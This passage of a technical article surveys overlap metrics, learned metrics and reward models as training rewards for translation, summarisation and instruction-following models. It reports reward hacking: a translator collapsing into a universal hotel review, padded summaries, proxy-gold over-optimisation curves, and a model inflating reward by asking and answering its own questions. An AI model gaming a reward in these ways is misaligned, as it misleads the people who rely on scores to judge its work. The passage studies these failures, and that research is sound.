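| Neural, cross-entropy | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Neural, refined on GLEU | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human translation | – | 4.82 |

Google offered three possible explanations: too few sentences, too small a BLEU gain, or a mismatch between BLEU and quality. The table allows a rough check of the second. The neural system beat the phrase-based one by 3.35 BLEU points and 0.59 rating points. At that rate, another 0.81 BLEU would raise ratings by 0.14 points, which a test of this size might miss. The result is therefore weak evidence that BLEU training doesn't help readers, but it gave Google no reason to do the extra training, and the company left it out of its experiments on production data.

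Decoding accounts for part of the BLEU gain. When beam search ranked translations by probability alone, refinement raised English–French BLEU on the development set from 30.3 to 32.0. Google's decoder could also correct for length and penalise translations that skipped parts of the source. With the best decoder settings for each model, the scores were 31.4 without refinement and 32.2 with it, so about half the advantage disappeared. Refinement had partly taught the model to translate the whole sentence, which the decoder could enforce with less computation.

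### Minimum risk training

Readers did notice the difference in an experiment by Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*. Their method samples up to 100 translations of a sentence, adds the human one, and gives each candidate y in this set S a weight:

Q(y) = p(y | x)^α / Σ p(y′ | x)^α, summed over all y′ in S

Training then raises the average smoothed BLEU under these weights. With α = 0.005 the weights are nearly equal. A candidate 500 million times as probable as another gets only about 1.1 times its weight, so unlikely but good translations still affect the average. The candidates always include the human translation, which has a perfect score, and this pulls the model towards human text much as the mixed loss does.

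Choshen and colleagues proved that this procedure doesn't maximise the expected reward, because it rescales probabilities within each sampled set. Even so, it raised average BLEU from 31.8 to 38.1 over five Chinese–English test sets. Two evaluators compared 100 translations without knowing their origin. One preferred minimum risk training in 54% of cases and cross-entropy in 22%, and the other in 53% and 25%.

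BLEU was also a better reward than the other rewards tested. Training on it lowered TER, the edit count, from 60.85 to 53.48 on the validation set. Training on TER itself lowered it only to 53.83 and left BLEU slightly below its starting point.

### Why the translation results differ

Shen and colleagues and Google used the same 2014 news test sets for two language pairs, which allows a rough comparison.

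| Languages and system | BLEU before | BLEU after |
|---|---|---|
| English–French, Shen and colleagues | 29.88 | 31.30 |
| English–French, Google | 38.95 | 39.92 |
| English–German, Shen and colleagues | 16.45 | 18.02 |
| English–German, Google | 24.67 | 24.60 |

The weaker starting model gained more each time. Kiegeland and Kreutzer's results fit this pattern, since their BLEU reward helped far more on unfamiliar talks than on familiar ones. Google's system also had a better decoder and a different reward, so the starting model probably doesn't explain everything.

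Shen and colleagues suggest that the Chinese–English gains were larger because those data have four references per sentence and because the languages are further apart. More references also generally raise BLEU scores, so the same improvement can add more points, though that would not explain why the two evaluators preferred the translations.

In *Lexicons and Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, Neubig (2016) trained seven Japanese–English models on scientific text and measured how much of the gain came from length. The table gives my averages over the seven models. The last row shows the results with smoothed BLEU as the reward.

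| Training and decoding | BLEU | Output / reference length |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 23.5 | 90% |
| Cross-entropy, bonus per word in decoding | 25.2 | 100% |
| Minimum risk training, no bonus | 26.1 | 98% |

Here a BLEU reward lengthened the output of a model that wrote too little, as expected from BLEU's brevity penalty. A bonus per word achieved about two thirds of the BLEU gain, so the remaining BLEU point or so must come from something other than length.

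Some of the benefit may not show up on ordinary test sets. Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, trained a German–English model on medical text and tested it on law, computing, the Koran and subtitles. Minimum risk training with BLEU left the score on medical text almost unchanged (58.9 before, 58.8 after) and raised the average on the other subjects from 11.2 to 12.0. Two native German speakers also checked for hallucinations, meaning translations that are at least partly fluent but unrelated to the source, and found that their share on the unfamiliar subjects fell from 33% to 26%.

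The hallucinations were often generic. The cross-entropy model translated a line of the Koran as "Do not drive or use machines", a stock warning from medicine leaflets. After training on BLEU, the output was clumsy and still wrong, but it included an attempt at translating a word from the source. In this case a BLEU reward made the output depend more on its input, the opposite of what the consensus argument predicts for chat. Wang and Sennrich attribute the change to training on the model's own samples, so another sequence-level reward might have had the same effect.

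### Overlap rewards in current translation models

The summarisers and translators described so far are outdated. Researchers now usually start from a large language model and train it with GRPO, and they seldom use BLEU as the only reward.

Feng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *MT-R1-Zero*, trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 with BLEU alone as the reward, and also with BLEU plus COMETKiwi, a learned metric that needs no reference translation. Neither reward included XCOMET, another learned metric.

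| Reward | English–Chinese BLEU | XCOMET | Chinese–English BLEU | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.14 | 69.83 | 18.23 | 84.99 |
| BLEU | 40.11 | 70.21 | 23.56 | 82.12 |
| BLEU and COMETKiwi | 40.97 | 76.36 | 23.98 | 86.17 |

Training on BLEU alone raised BLEU by nine points in one translation direction and five in the other, while XCOMET barely rose in the first and fell in the second. Feng and colleagues describe the resulting translations as literal. Adding COMETKiwi, a learned metric, to the reward improved XCOMET in both directions without lowering BLEU. Ratings from readers would be more convincing, since these scores are all automatic and XCOMET may share some of COMETKiwi's biases. In *Structured Document Translation via Format Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the largest gain on COMET likewise came from a reward based on chrF rather than BLEU.

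Some recent translation work still rewards overlap with a reference, but only as one term among several. The reward in *Better Literary Translation* (2026) is a reward model's score, typically between −3 and 3, plus 0.05 times BLEU and a penalty for a badly formatted answer. Despite its small weight, the BLEU term matters, since 20 points of BLEU add as much as a full point from the reward model. The reward in the *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (2025) combines XCOMET scores, a language model's grade, and the overlap of key terms with the reference. It also includes a penalty for repetition, because outputs tended to become repetitive late in training.

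## BLEU as a reward for instruction-following language models

*BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that BLEU worked about as well as a reward model for training three small language models to follow instructions. By the consensus argument, BLEU should be a poor reward for instructions such as "suggest four headlines", which have many good answers. These experiments are the strongest evidence against rejecting BLEU as a reward altogether.

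### Agreement with people's choices

Before training anything, they checked whether people preferred the answer with the higher BLEU score when comparing two answers. They used 889 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users judge two models' answers to their own question, and left out ties. Several language models wrote the reference answers used to compute BLEU.

| Way of choosing | Agreement with users |
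|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference from Qwen2.5-0.5B | 60.9% |
| The longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, five references from different models | 74.2% |
| Reward model, 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model, 27 billion parameters | 77.6% |

The paper's introduction gives 75.6% for the larger reward model instead of 77.6%, so BLEU was either 1.4 or 3.4 points behind it. The sampling error on each figure is about 1.5 points, so BLEU came close in either case.

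Neither n-gram precision nor the brevity penalty alone reached high agreement. Used alone, precision favours short fragments, and the brevity penalty always favours the longer answer when the reference is longer than both answers.

Across reference models, agreement also fell as the gap in length between references and answers grew (correlation −0.78). Gemini's references were 4.5 times as long as the answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's were 1.6 times as long, and a single Claude reference gave over 72% agreement. Chang and colleagues suggest that the many unmatched n-grams in long texts obscure the useful signal.

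The brevity penalty is another possible explanation. Suppose one answer is 10% longer than another. If the reference is 1.6 times as long as the shorter answer, the longer answer's brevity factor is 1.16 times the shorter one's. If the reference is 4.5 times as long, the longer answer's factor is 1.5 times the shorter one's, and length can easily outweigh content.

Padding can raise BLEU when an answer is shorter than its reference, as the wrong word "buy" did in the station example. For a fixed number of matches, the score of a long text is roughly proportional to exp(1 − r/c)/c, where c is its length and r is the reference length. This is highest when c equals r. If a 200-token answer has a 300-token reference, adding 100 tokens that match nothing raises its BLEU by about 10%.

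In a larger sample of 18,219 comparisons, BLEU came closest to the reward models on writing and code. It did poorly on mathematics and reasoning, where equivalent answers can look quite different. But the models in these comparisons had not been trained to raise BLEU against these references, so high agreement does not show that BLEU is safe to optimise.

### Training on low-scoring prompts

Chang and colleagues took 50,000 examples, mostly writing tasks, from Tülu 3, an open collection of instructions with answers. People wrote 45% of the reference answers, and language models such as ChatGPT wrote the rest. The base model answered every prompt, and the researchers kept the 5,000 prompts whose answers had the lowest BLEU scores as the training set.

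They then ran GRPO for one pass through these prompts, sampling eight answers of up to 512 tokens for each. Llama-3.1-8B was poor at following instructions, so they first gave it supervised training on all 50,000 examples. For the controls, they replaced BLEU with an 8-billion-parameter reward model or with random numbers, or trained on the same references with cross-entropy.

The table gives averages over four benchmarks of user requests and multi-turn questions. GPT-4.1-mini graded the answers, and such automatic judges have their own biases.

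| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
| Cross-entropy, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Cross-entropy, 1,250 steps | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| BLEU reward, 1,250 steps | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Reward model, 1,250 steps | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Developer's own instruction-tuned version | 51.2 | 39.6 | 40.1 |

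Training on BLEU gave slightly better results than training on the reward model for Llama, but results 1.3 to 2.4 points worse for the Qwen models. Training on a random reward barely helped one Qwen model and harmed the other, so the gains from BLEU are not just a side effect of running GRPO.

BLEU compares less favourably with cross-entropy. After one pass, cross-entropy trailed BLEU on both Qwen models, but it had made far fewer updates. With the number of updates matched, cross-entropy beat BLEU on both Qwen models and tied with it on Llama. The two methods are hard to compare fairly, but each GRPO step takes more computation because it also has to generate answers. These results show that a model trained on BLEU can learn from the references, but not that it learns more than it would from plain imitation.

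On WildBench's creative tasks, where a single reference seems least adequate, Qwen2.5-7B scored 66.7 when trained on BLEU, 67.2 when trained on the reward model, and 60.4 after one pass of cross-entropy training. For the 3-billion-parameter model, training on BLEU scored three points lower than training on the reward model. The judge graded only one answer per prompt, so a loss of variety would not show up in these scores.

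### Human ratings, facts and style

Two people compared Qwen2.5-7B's answers to 120 prompts after BLEU training with its answers after reward-model training. Both had co-written the paper, but they had not seen any outputs before and did not know which model had written which answer. One rated the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good in 67.5% of cases, and the other in 52.5%.

Those figures count ties in BLEU's favour. The reward model's answers won the remaining 39 and 57 comparisons, or 96 in total. Both raters had a preference on only 63 prompts, so at least 57 judgements were ties. That leaves at most 87 outright wins for BLEU, a difference small enough to be chance. The test supports the paper's conclusion that the two were about equally good, but it was too small to rule out a modest gap.

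Chang and colleagues also checked facts with VeriScore, a program that extracts claims from an answer and looks for support in web search results. It found support for a larger share of the BLEU-trained model's claims on all three question sets. On FreshQA, for example, the share was 63.9%, compared with 56.0% for reward-model training and 57.2% for cross-entropy training.

However, VeriScore gives credit for safe, general statements. When asked the age of the oldest living person, the BLEU-trained model chose Kane Tanaka, gave a wrong birth date, and falsely claimed that Tanaka was still alive in October 2023. It added that Tanaka had lived through two world wars and seen many technological advances, and VeriScore counted these as supported claims. The other two models also got the answer wrong.

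The next table gives the mean number of tokens per answer over the four benchmarks, with the rate of repeated word sequences in brackets.

| Model | Cross-entropy | Reward model | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 947 (20.1%) | 554 (13.2%) | 686 (15.5%) |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1,260 (22.6%) | 701 (15.9%) | 922 (19.5%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 675 (17.4%) | 764 (16.0%) | 578 (18.9%) |

Training with BLEU produced longer answers than training with the reward model on Qwen, and shorter ones on Llama. The paper does not give answer lengths for the starting models, so it is unclear whether BLEU training lengthened or shortened their answers. On Llama, the BLEU-trained model had the shortest answers and the most repetition, although repetition usually rises with length.

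The clearest sign of generic text was in the opening words. After BLEU training, Qwen2.5-3B began 51.6% of its answers with "Certainly!" and Qwen2.5-7B began 27.1% that way. The word appears in under 1% of the references, so matching them can hardly explain its frequency. After training with the reward model, the two models began 70.6% and 35.2% of their answers, respectively, with "Sure!" Chang and colleagues think GRPO amplified a slight tendency from Qwen's pretraining, which fits the evidence that policy gradients concentrate probability. The opener also barely lowers BLEU, because two unmatched tokens have little effect on the precision of a long answer.

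### What changed since 2016

The paper credits its success to stronger base models, better references and better training algorithms. It did not compare GRPO with SCST, so it provides no direct evidence about the algorithm's contribution. Its smaller experiments on Qwen2.5-7B, which used 1,000 prompts each, provide more evidence about the prompts and references.

Prompt selection made a large difference. The average benchmark score was 45.3 after training on the prompts with the lowest initial BLEU, 40.7 on random prompts and 33.4 on the prompts with the highest, slightly below the untrained model's 34.3. Results from training with the reward model were much less sensitive to prompt selection.

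In one example from the paper, the prompt asked for four headlines about renewable energy. The base model wrote a programming exercise with some Korean text, while the BLEU-trained model wrote four headlines. BLEU can separate these answers with almost any sensible reference, even if it is a poor guide to which of two good sets of headlines is better. Much of the gain from the hard prompts may therefore come from teaching a capable model to do the task at all.

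Using Tülu 3's mixture of human and machine answers as references gave the best result, 45.3, and using five references per prompt gave 44.2. Single references from Claude gave 42.4, and those from the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave 41.9, so the strength of the model that wrote them made little difference. Gemini's references gave only 34.6. They averaged 670 tokens, while the trained model could write no more than 512, so even a perfect answer would usually have received a brevity penalty.

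Long references have one advantage over the captions and chat replies used in earlier work. Two texts of several hundred tokens on the same topic nearly always share some four-word sequences, so BLEU is rarely zero and most samples give the model something to learn from.

Training was also short. The run on 1,000 hard prompts did as well as the one on 5,000, which suggests that most of the benefit came early. Chang and colleagues did not train for much longer to see whether quality would fall. They also did not measure variety among several answers to one prompt or test casual conversation, where the harm should be greatest according to the consensus argument.

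### Independent tests

Results from other groups are less favourable to BLEU. In *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) also used GRPO, but on 10,000 randomly chosen prompts with references from GPT-4o-mini. The table gives averages over five instruction-following benchmarks. The last row is for their own reward, which checks for keywords from the reference and for features of style such as length and formatting.

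| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 11.6 | 40.9 |
| Random reward | 11.0 | 12.6 | 12.7 |
| BLEU reward | 23.8 | 31.6 | 39.4 |
| Cross-entropy | 26.7 | 36.3 | 43.1 |
| Reward model | 28.8 | 37.3 | 44.3 |
| Keywords and style | 31.1 | 39.8 | 46.3 |

Training with BLEU as the reward more than doubled the scores of both Qwen base models, which confirms that they can learn from it. But their scores were five to six points lower than with the reward model, and also lower than with cross-entropy. Choosing prompts at random probably explains part of the difference from the earlier results, since BLEU also did worse on random prompts in those results.

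Llama had already been instruction-tuned, and training it on BLEU lowered its average score. Its accuracy on IFEval, which tests instructions that a program can check, fell from 76.8% to 69.2%, although its win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 34.3% to 39.6%. The lower average supports the view that BLEU mainly helps models that don't yet follow instructions. Noise may also have contributed, since training on random rewards nearly destroyed the same model's performance.

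BLEU can miss a factual error because an answer that denies a fact can share most of its n-grams with one that affirms it. In one printed example, the question was whether the Facebook corporation had changed its name. The BLEU-trained model incorrectly answered no in a long paragraph about the company's products and branding, while the cross-entropy model correctly answered yes in one sentence. The model trained with a reward model also gave a long, wrong answer, so the fault was not unique to BLEU.

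Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, tested the released BLEU-trained models on three chat benchmarks and one creative writing benchmark. The BLEU-trained Qwen model averaged 19.7, compared with 30.3 for a model they trained from the same base model with a reward model and no reasoning step. For Llama, the averages were 11.6 and 19.3. The training data differed, so the reward may not account for the whole gap. On Arena-Hard v2, the BLEU-trained Qwen model scored higher, 12.8 to 8.8.

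BLEU is still faster to compute than a reward model. Chang and colleagues found it up to 48 times faster than their smaller reward model, and Filipek cut the time to score 256 texts of 1,024 tokens from 0.76 to 0.02 seconds by moving the BLEU calculation to a graphics processor. But scoring is a small part of training. In Jiang and colleagues' runs, a full step took 122 seconds with BLEU and 132 with a reward model, only 7% less. BLEU saves more by removing the need to collect human preferences and train a reward model, provided good references already exist.

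### Other overlap rewards

The keyword reward in Jiang and colleagues' work measures a form of overlap with the reference. It takes about 15% of the reference's words as keywords, finds the longest series of them that the output contains in the same order, and divides the length of that series by the number of keyword occurrences in whichever text has more. They also tried rewarding the share of keywords that appeared anywhere in the output. Like recall-based ROUGE, that version did not penalize length, so the model wrote extremely long answers, and its average score fell from 31.1 to 17.8.

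Their keyword reward produced about as much variety as a reward model, with self-BLEU over five samples per prompt of 24.0 and 23.9 respectively. Scoring outputs against references therefore does not necessarily make samples more alike, at least when the reward leaves most of the wording free.

Spoken question answering has a narrower range of good answers, and plain BLEU has done better there. *Advancing Speech Understanding in Speech-Aware Language Models with GRPO* (2025) compared BLEU, METEOR and three versions of ROUGE as rewards. Each gave the best result on its own metric, usually with lower scores on others, and BLEU had the best average. For long-form answers, *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) uses ROUGE and BERTScore only as baselines for a small learned scorer.

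A reward can improve overlap on single words while reducing it on longer sequences. *SDR* (2026) compares GRPO rewards for radiology reports. For one model, one of the five rewards gave the highest BLEU-1 (0.379) but the lowest BLEU-3 (0.191).

Some recent rewards penalize long outputs directly. *Reinforcement Learning for improving Large Language Models' Catalan text simplification capabilities* (2026) trains on SARI, an overlap metric that compares a simplified sentence with both the original and human simplifications. To stop the model from always writing too much, it sharply reduces the reward when an output is more than five words longer than its reference. A second penalty discourages copying the original sentence.

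## Learned metrics and reward models

BLEU gives a low score to a good translation whose wording differs from the reference, but a network trained on human judgements can score it highly. Researchers have therefore replaced overlap metrics with learned metrics in translation and with reward models in most other text generation. These scorers usually agree with people better than BLEU does on ordinary outputs. But a generator trained to maximise their scores soon stops producing ordinary outputs, and the same problems with length and genericness return, sometimes more severely.

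### Training on ratings and on choices

BLEURT and COMET are learned metrics for translation. Each is a pretrained language model trained further to predict human ratings of translations. BLEURT takes the translation and a human reference as input, and COMET also takes the source sentence. In the simplest version, training minimizes the squared error (m − h)², where m is the metric's score and h is the human rating.

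Reward models usually learn from choices instead. Annotators see two answers to one prompt and pick the better one. As Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey, describe, the network typically follows the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The loss is −log P for the answer the annotator chose. It is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the chosen answer scores 2 points higher, and 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to every score does not change it.

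Both losses depend only on the texts in the training data, so they don't directly constrain the score of a text unlike any of those, such as a reply that repeats one phrase forty times. The network still gives such a text a score, which may be high. Training a generator on this score will push it toward the unfamiliar texts that score well.

The network can also learn a misleading pattern from its training texts. In the Chatbot Arena comparisons that Chang and colleagues used, the longer answer won 65.1% of the time. A reward model given only which answer was longer would minimise its loss by scoring the longer one 0.62 points higher. That is a reasonable guess when comparing two answers by existing models, but training a generator on this score would reward padding.

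### One translation for every sentence

In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained translation models on each of six metrics to test what the metrics reward. They first trained the models with cross-entropy, then used minimum risk training with 12 beam-search candidates per sentence.

Training an English-to-German translation model on BLEURT eventually caused it to output a hotel review for a large part of the test set. The German text praises the hotel's location and helpful staff twice, in slightly different words, and includes the non-existent word "hilfehilfsbereit". Two versions that differ by one capital letter made up 1,075 of the 3,003 outputs. The text's BLEURT score was 0.87 against the reference "123", 0.90 against "a", and 0.83 against a wish for sunshine.

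By then the model's BLEURT score had risen 15% above its starting value, while BLEU had fallen to zero and COMET had turned negative. The entropy of the outputs was 6.58 bits, equivalent to about 96 equally common sentences. The 3,003 human translations had an entropy of 11.55 bits, the maximum for that many sentences, because no two were the same.

This output is as generic as possible, but the consensus argument does not explain it. "I am going to" scores well on overlap because it shares words with many real replies. The hotel review shares no words with "123" and scores well because of an error in BLEURT.

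Yan and colleagues trace the review to the English–German training set, which contains many near-identical hotel reviews, so the translation model produces such sentences easily. They suspect that BLEURT fails to penalize them because of its own training data, which derives from translation corpora. German–English training on BARTScore, which rates a text by the probability a language model assigns to it, instead produced long strings of "Mallorca!", perhaps because repetition is easy to predict.

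Training on BLEURT also ruined English–Chinese translation, but it raised COMET as well as BLEURT in all three directions into English. Training on COMET caused no collapse in any direction. From English to German, it raised COMET by 13% and lowered BLEU by 15%, which could mean the translations were worse or just freer. Yan and colleagues looked for flaws by checking whether the metrics disagreed, so they would have missed any flaw that all the metrics share.

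Averaging BLEURT with the word-matching BERTScore removed the universal translation, and output entropy returned to 11.55 bits. Adding cross-entropy to the loss also prevented the collapse. Both remedies tie the output to the words of the reference, a dependence that learned metrics were meant to remove.

### Judging a translator by its own metric

A collapse into hotel reviews is easy to notice. The more common problem is a modest gain on the metric that is partly or wholly false. Researchers who evaluate with the metric they optimised can't tell how much of the gain is real. *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) calls this metric interference.

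They studied it mainly with minimum Bayes risk decoding, using a metric to choose among 20 sampled translations. These are results for English–Chinese:

| Choice of translation | COMET | BLEURT | BLEU | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 87.22 | 72.89 | 44.46 | 43.23 |
| Chosen by COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 40.21 | 39.75 |
| Chosen by BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 39.14 | 38.91 |

Each metric gives higher scores to translations that were chosen using it. When COMET is not used to choose the translations, a gain of more than one COMET point normally means that people prefer the new system over 90% of the time, but here even the BLEURT scores show no improvement.

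The fall in BLEU proves little, since a good paraphrase also lowers it. The sentence-level comparison is more convincing. When Pombal and colleagues switched to a larger model, COMET and chrF mostly rose or fell together. When they used COMET to choose translations, COMET rose by almost two points even on sentences where chrF did not change. COMET showed the same kind of inflation when plotted against human ratings from the 2024 translation competition.

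The usual precaution is to evaluate with a different metric from the one used for selection, but learned metrics share training data and architectures. Selecting translations by BLEURT also inflated COMET scores relative to chrF, though less than selecting by COMET did. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) takes more precautions than most work in this area. It selects with one metric, evaluates with five others, two of which measure overlap, and adds human ratings for English–Japanese.

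In the 2025 competition at WMT, the main annual conference on machine translation, the organisers first ranked systems by a mixture of learned metrics and prompted language models. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, warned that this ranking might favour systems that used such metrics to pick their outputs. Tencent's Hunyuan-MT, entered as Shy-hunyuan-MT, came first in every language pair except English–Bhojpuri. The XCOMET scores and language-model grades in its reward were closely related to three of the scores used in the ranking.

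People then scored the translations from 0 to 100. The table shows five of the language pairs where the automatic ranking put Hunyuan-MT first. The ranks count the human translation as one of the systems.

| From English into | Hunyuan-MT | Best AI system | Hunyuan-MT's rank with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 88.2 | 88.4 | 2–4 |
| Russian | 80.2 | 83.4 | 2 |
| Japanese | 79.9 | 85.8 | 8–12 |
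| Icelandic | 63.2 | 77.6 | 5 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 3.2 | 77.0 | 11–16 |

In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) suggest that the reward may explain the gap between the two rankings. They note similar drops for other systems, at least some of which used metrics in training or reranking. The Arabic result probably has a simpler cause. Many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian variety, and metrics are unlikely to penalize this if their input doesn't specify the requested variety.

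Hunyuan-MT was still the best system in the competition's constrained category for ten language pairs. The metrics ranked it roughly correctly but overstated its lead. *HY-MT1.5 Technical Report* (2025) describes a follow-up model trained with a different reward, in which a language model grades accuracy, fluency, consistency and cultural fit separately.

Learned metrics have also become less useful as translations have improved. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) tested whether reference-free metrics ranked translations as people had. They used about 200 paragraphs for each of two language pairs, with eight translations of each paragraph from the 2025 systems. The best metric had a Kendall correlation of 0.05 for Chinese and 0.09 for Russian. A correlation of 0.05 means ordering about 53 of every 100 pairs correctly,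 compared with 50 by guessing. Prompted language models that compared two translations at a time did better, with correlations of up to 0.23 and 0.31.

Some of those translations came from systems tuned on related metrics, which may have lowered the correlations. Even so, when a score barely separates good translations from each other, reinforcement learning on that score mostly amplifies noise and bias.

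### ROUGE against a reward model

Summarisation was the first task where a reward model clearly beat an overlap metric as a target. In *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected about 65,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, trained a reward model on them with the pairwise loss, and optimised a language model against it with PPO. People preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large.

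The trained models also wrote longer summaries. Adjusting for length lowered the preference for the larger, 6.7-billion-parameter model from about 70% to about 65%, so length accounted for some of the gain but far from all of it.

"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" compared its reward model with ROUGE by sampling N summaries of each post and keeping the one that each score ranked highest. As N grew, the summaries chosen by ROUGE stopped improving sooner than those chosen by the reward model, and at a much lower level of human preference. Unlike in the earlier experiments with ROUGE as a training reward, optimisation failures could not affect the result, because both scores chose from the same model's samples.

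The reward model also failed under heavy optimisation. The researchers trained a series of models that were allowed to move progressively further from the supervised one. As that distance grew, human preference for the summaries rose and then fell, while the reward model's predicted preference kept rising. The most heavily optimised summaries still gave the rough gist of each post, but they were long and badly written. Several used the same misspelled phrases about different problems and ended with the stock plea "pls halp", which no annotator had asked for.

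### The gap between proxy and gold

Collecting enough human ratings to trace such a curve in detail is expensive, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

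They measured how far training had moved the language model by the KL divergence. This is the average, over the trained model's outputs, of the log of their probability under the trained model divided by their probability under the starting model. With d as its square root, the gold score after reinforcement learning followed

gold(d) = d (α − β log d)

where the starting model's gold score is zero. For best-of-n sampling, which keeps the sample with the highest proxy score, the curve was d(α − βd). The constants α and β depend on the proxy. A larger α means a faster initial gain, and a larger β means an earlier and steeper decline.

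With α = 1 and β = 0.4, values chosen only for illustration, the derivative α − β log d − β is zero at log d = α/β − 1 = 1.5. The gold score therefore peaks at 1.79, where d is 4.5 and the KL divergence is about 20. It falls to 0.79 at d = 10, and at d = 12.2 the model is no better than when it started. Someone watching only the proxy score could see it rise throughout.

Larger proxies and more comparisons raised the gold score that training could reach. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies learned almost nothing. A larger language model gained less from optimisation because it started better, but its gold score peaked at about the same KL divergence. The larger model therefore did not exploit the proxy any sooner, though this comparison covered only two sizes.

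The gold model is the main weakness of the design. It is another neural network, built much like the proxies, and the experiment treats any bias they share as quality. If both overrate long answers, the experiment can't detect it. The measured gap between proxy and gold is therefore a conservative estimate of the gap between a proxy and human judgment.

Later work showed that over-optimisation can occur without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the chosen and rejected answers. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO and two similar methods produce the same kind of rise and fall in quality. Quality often began to decline before the first pass through the data was complete.

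Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that whether a small KL divergence keeps a model safe depends on the proxy's errors. If extremely large errors are common enough (a heavy-tailed distribution), a model can reach an arbitrarily high proxy score at almost no KL divergence, with no gain in true quality. The open reward models they examined did not seem to have errors of this kind, but the hotel review shows that a learned score can have very large errors on particular texts.

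### How much of the reward is length

Researchers have studied length more than any other bias, partly because it is easy to measure. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) trained language models with PPO on three preference datasets, and rewards and answer lengths rose together. To separate the two, they grouped answers by length and measured how much the reward had risen within each group.

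Suppose that 80% of a model's answers are short, with a mean reward of 1, and 20% are long, with a mean reward of 2. The overall mean is 1.2. After training, short answers average 1.1 and long ones 2.1, but now 80% are long, so the mean is 1.9. Only 0.1 of the 0.7 gain came from higher rewards for answers of a given length, and the other 0.6 came from writing more long answers.

"A Long Way to Go: Investigating Length Correlations in RLHF" reports that on two of its three data sets, most of the gain in reward came from longer outputs. Training with a reward based on length alone reproduced most of the improvement over the supervised model. However, an automatic judge measured that improvement, and such judges also tend to favor long answers, so the result casts as much doubt on the evaluation as on the reward.

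The problem persists in current systems. In *From Production Traffic to Post-Training*, Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues (2026) describe how the company T-Tech trained a model that now handles 116 million requests a month from its internal applications. They tested their methods on Qwen3-8B. The scores below are win rates against a fixed baseline, as judged by a language model, and the lengths are mean tokens per answer.

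| Training | Public test: score | Length | In-house test: score | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 74.9 | 1,388 | 54.8 | 308 |
| DPO | 85.1 | 2,064 | 57.4 | 384 |
| DPO, favouring shorter chosen answers | 85.6 | 2,010 | 57.1 | 375 |
| GRPO with length penalty | 82.7 | 1,274 | 59.1 | 362 |
| GRPO with length penalty and stronger KL penalty | 86.0 | 1,220 | 58.3 | 320 |

DPO made answers to the public test 49% longer, and rebalancing the preference data barely helped. GRPO with the reward model's score as its only signal was worse. The model learned to answer the user, then ask and answer further questions of its own. The reward kept rising because the reward model gave long text higher scores and had presumably been trained on few answers of this kind.

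The remedy compares each answer's length with that of a much larger model's answer to the same prompt. If R is the reward,

new reward = R × (1 − a) when R is positive, and R × (1 + a) when R is negative

where a rises from 0 to 1 as the relative deviation in length goes from 10% to 30%. An answer 20% too long loses half of a positive reward, and one 30% too long loses all of it. The sign matters, because multiplying a negative reward by a number below 1 would make a bad answer better off for being long. (The formula as printed uses the ratio of the two lengths, which would cancel the reward of an answer of exactly the right length. The accompanying text refers to deviation, so the version here is probably what they ran.)

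With this penalty and a KL penalty ten times as strong, GRPO matched or slightly beat DPO on both tests, with answers 41% and 17% shorter. So on these tests, DPO's extra length wasn't needed to get the scores the judge gave it.

Preference data can pass on a tendency toward longer answers. When Tsymboi and colleagues added the company's own preference pairs to the reward model's training data, the 32-billion-parameter model's answers to the in-house test grew from 286 to 362 tokens and its score fell from 70.7 to 68.6. They suspect that the reward model learned superficial stylistic features from those pairs.

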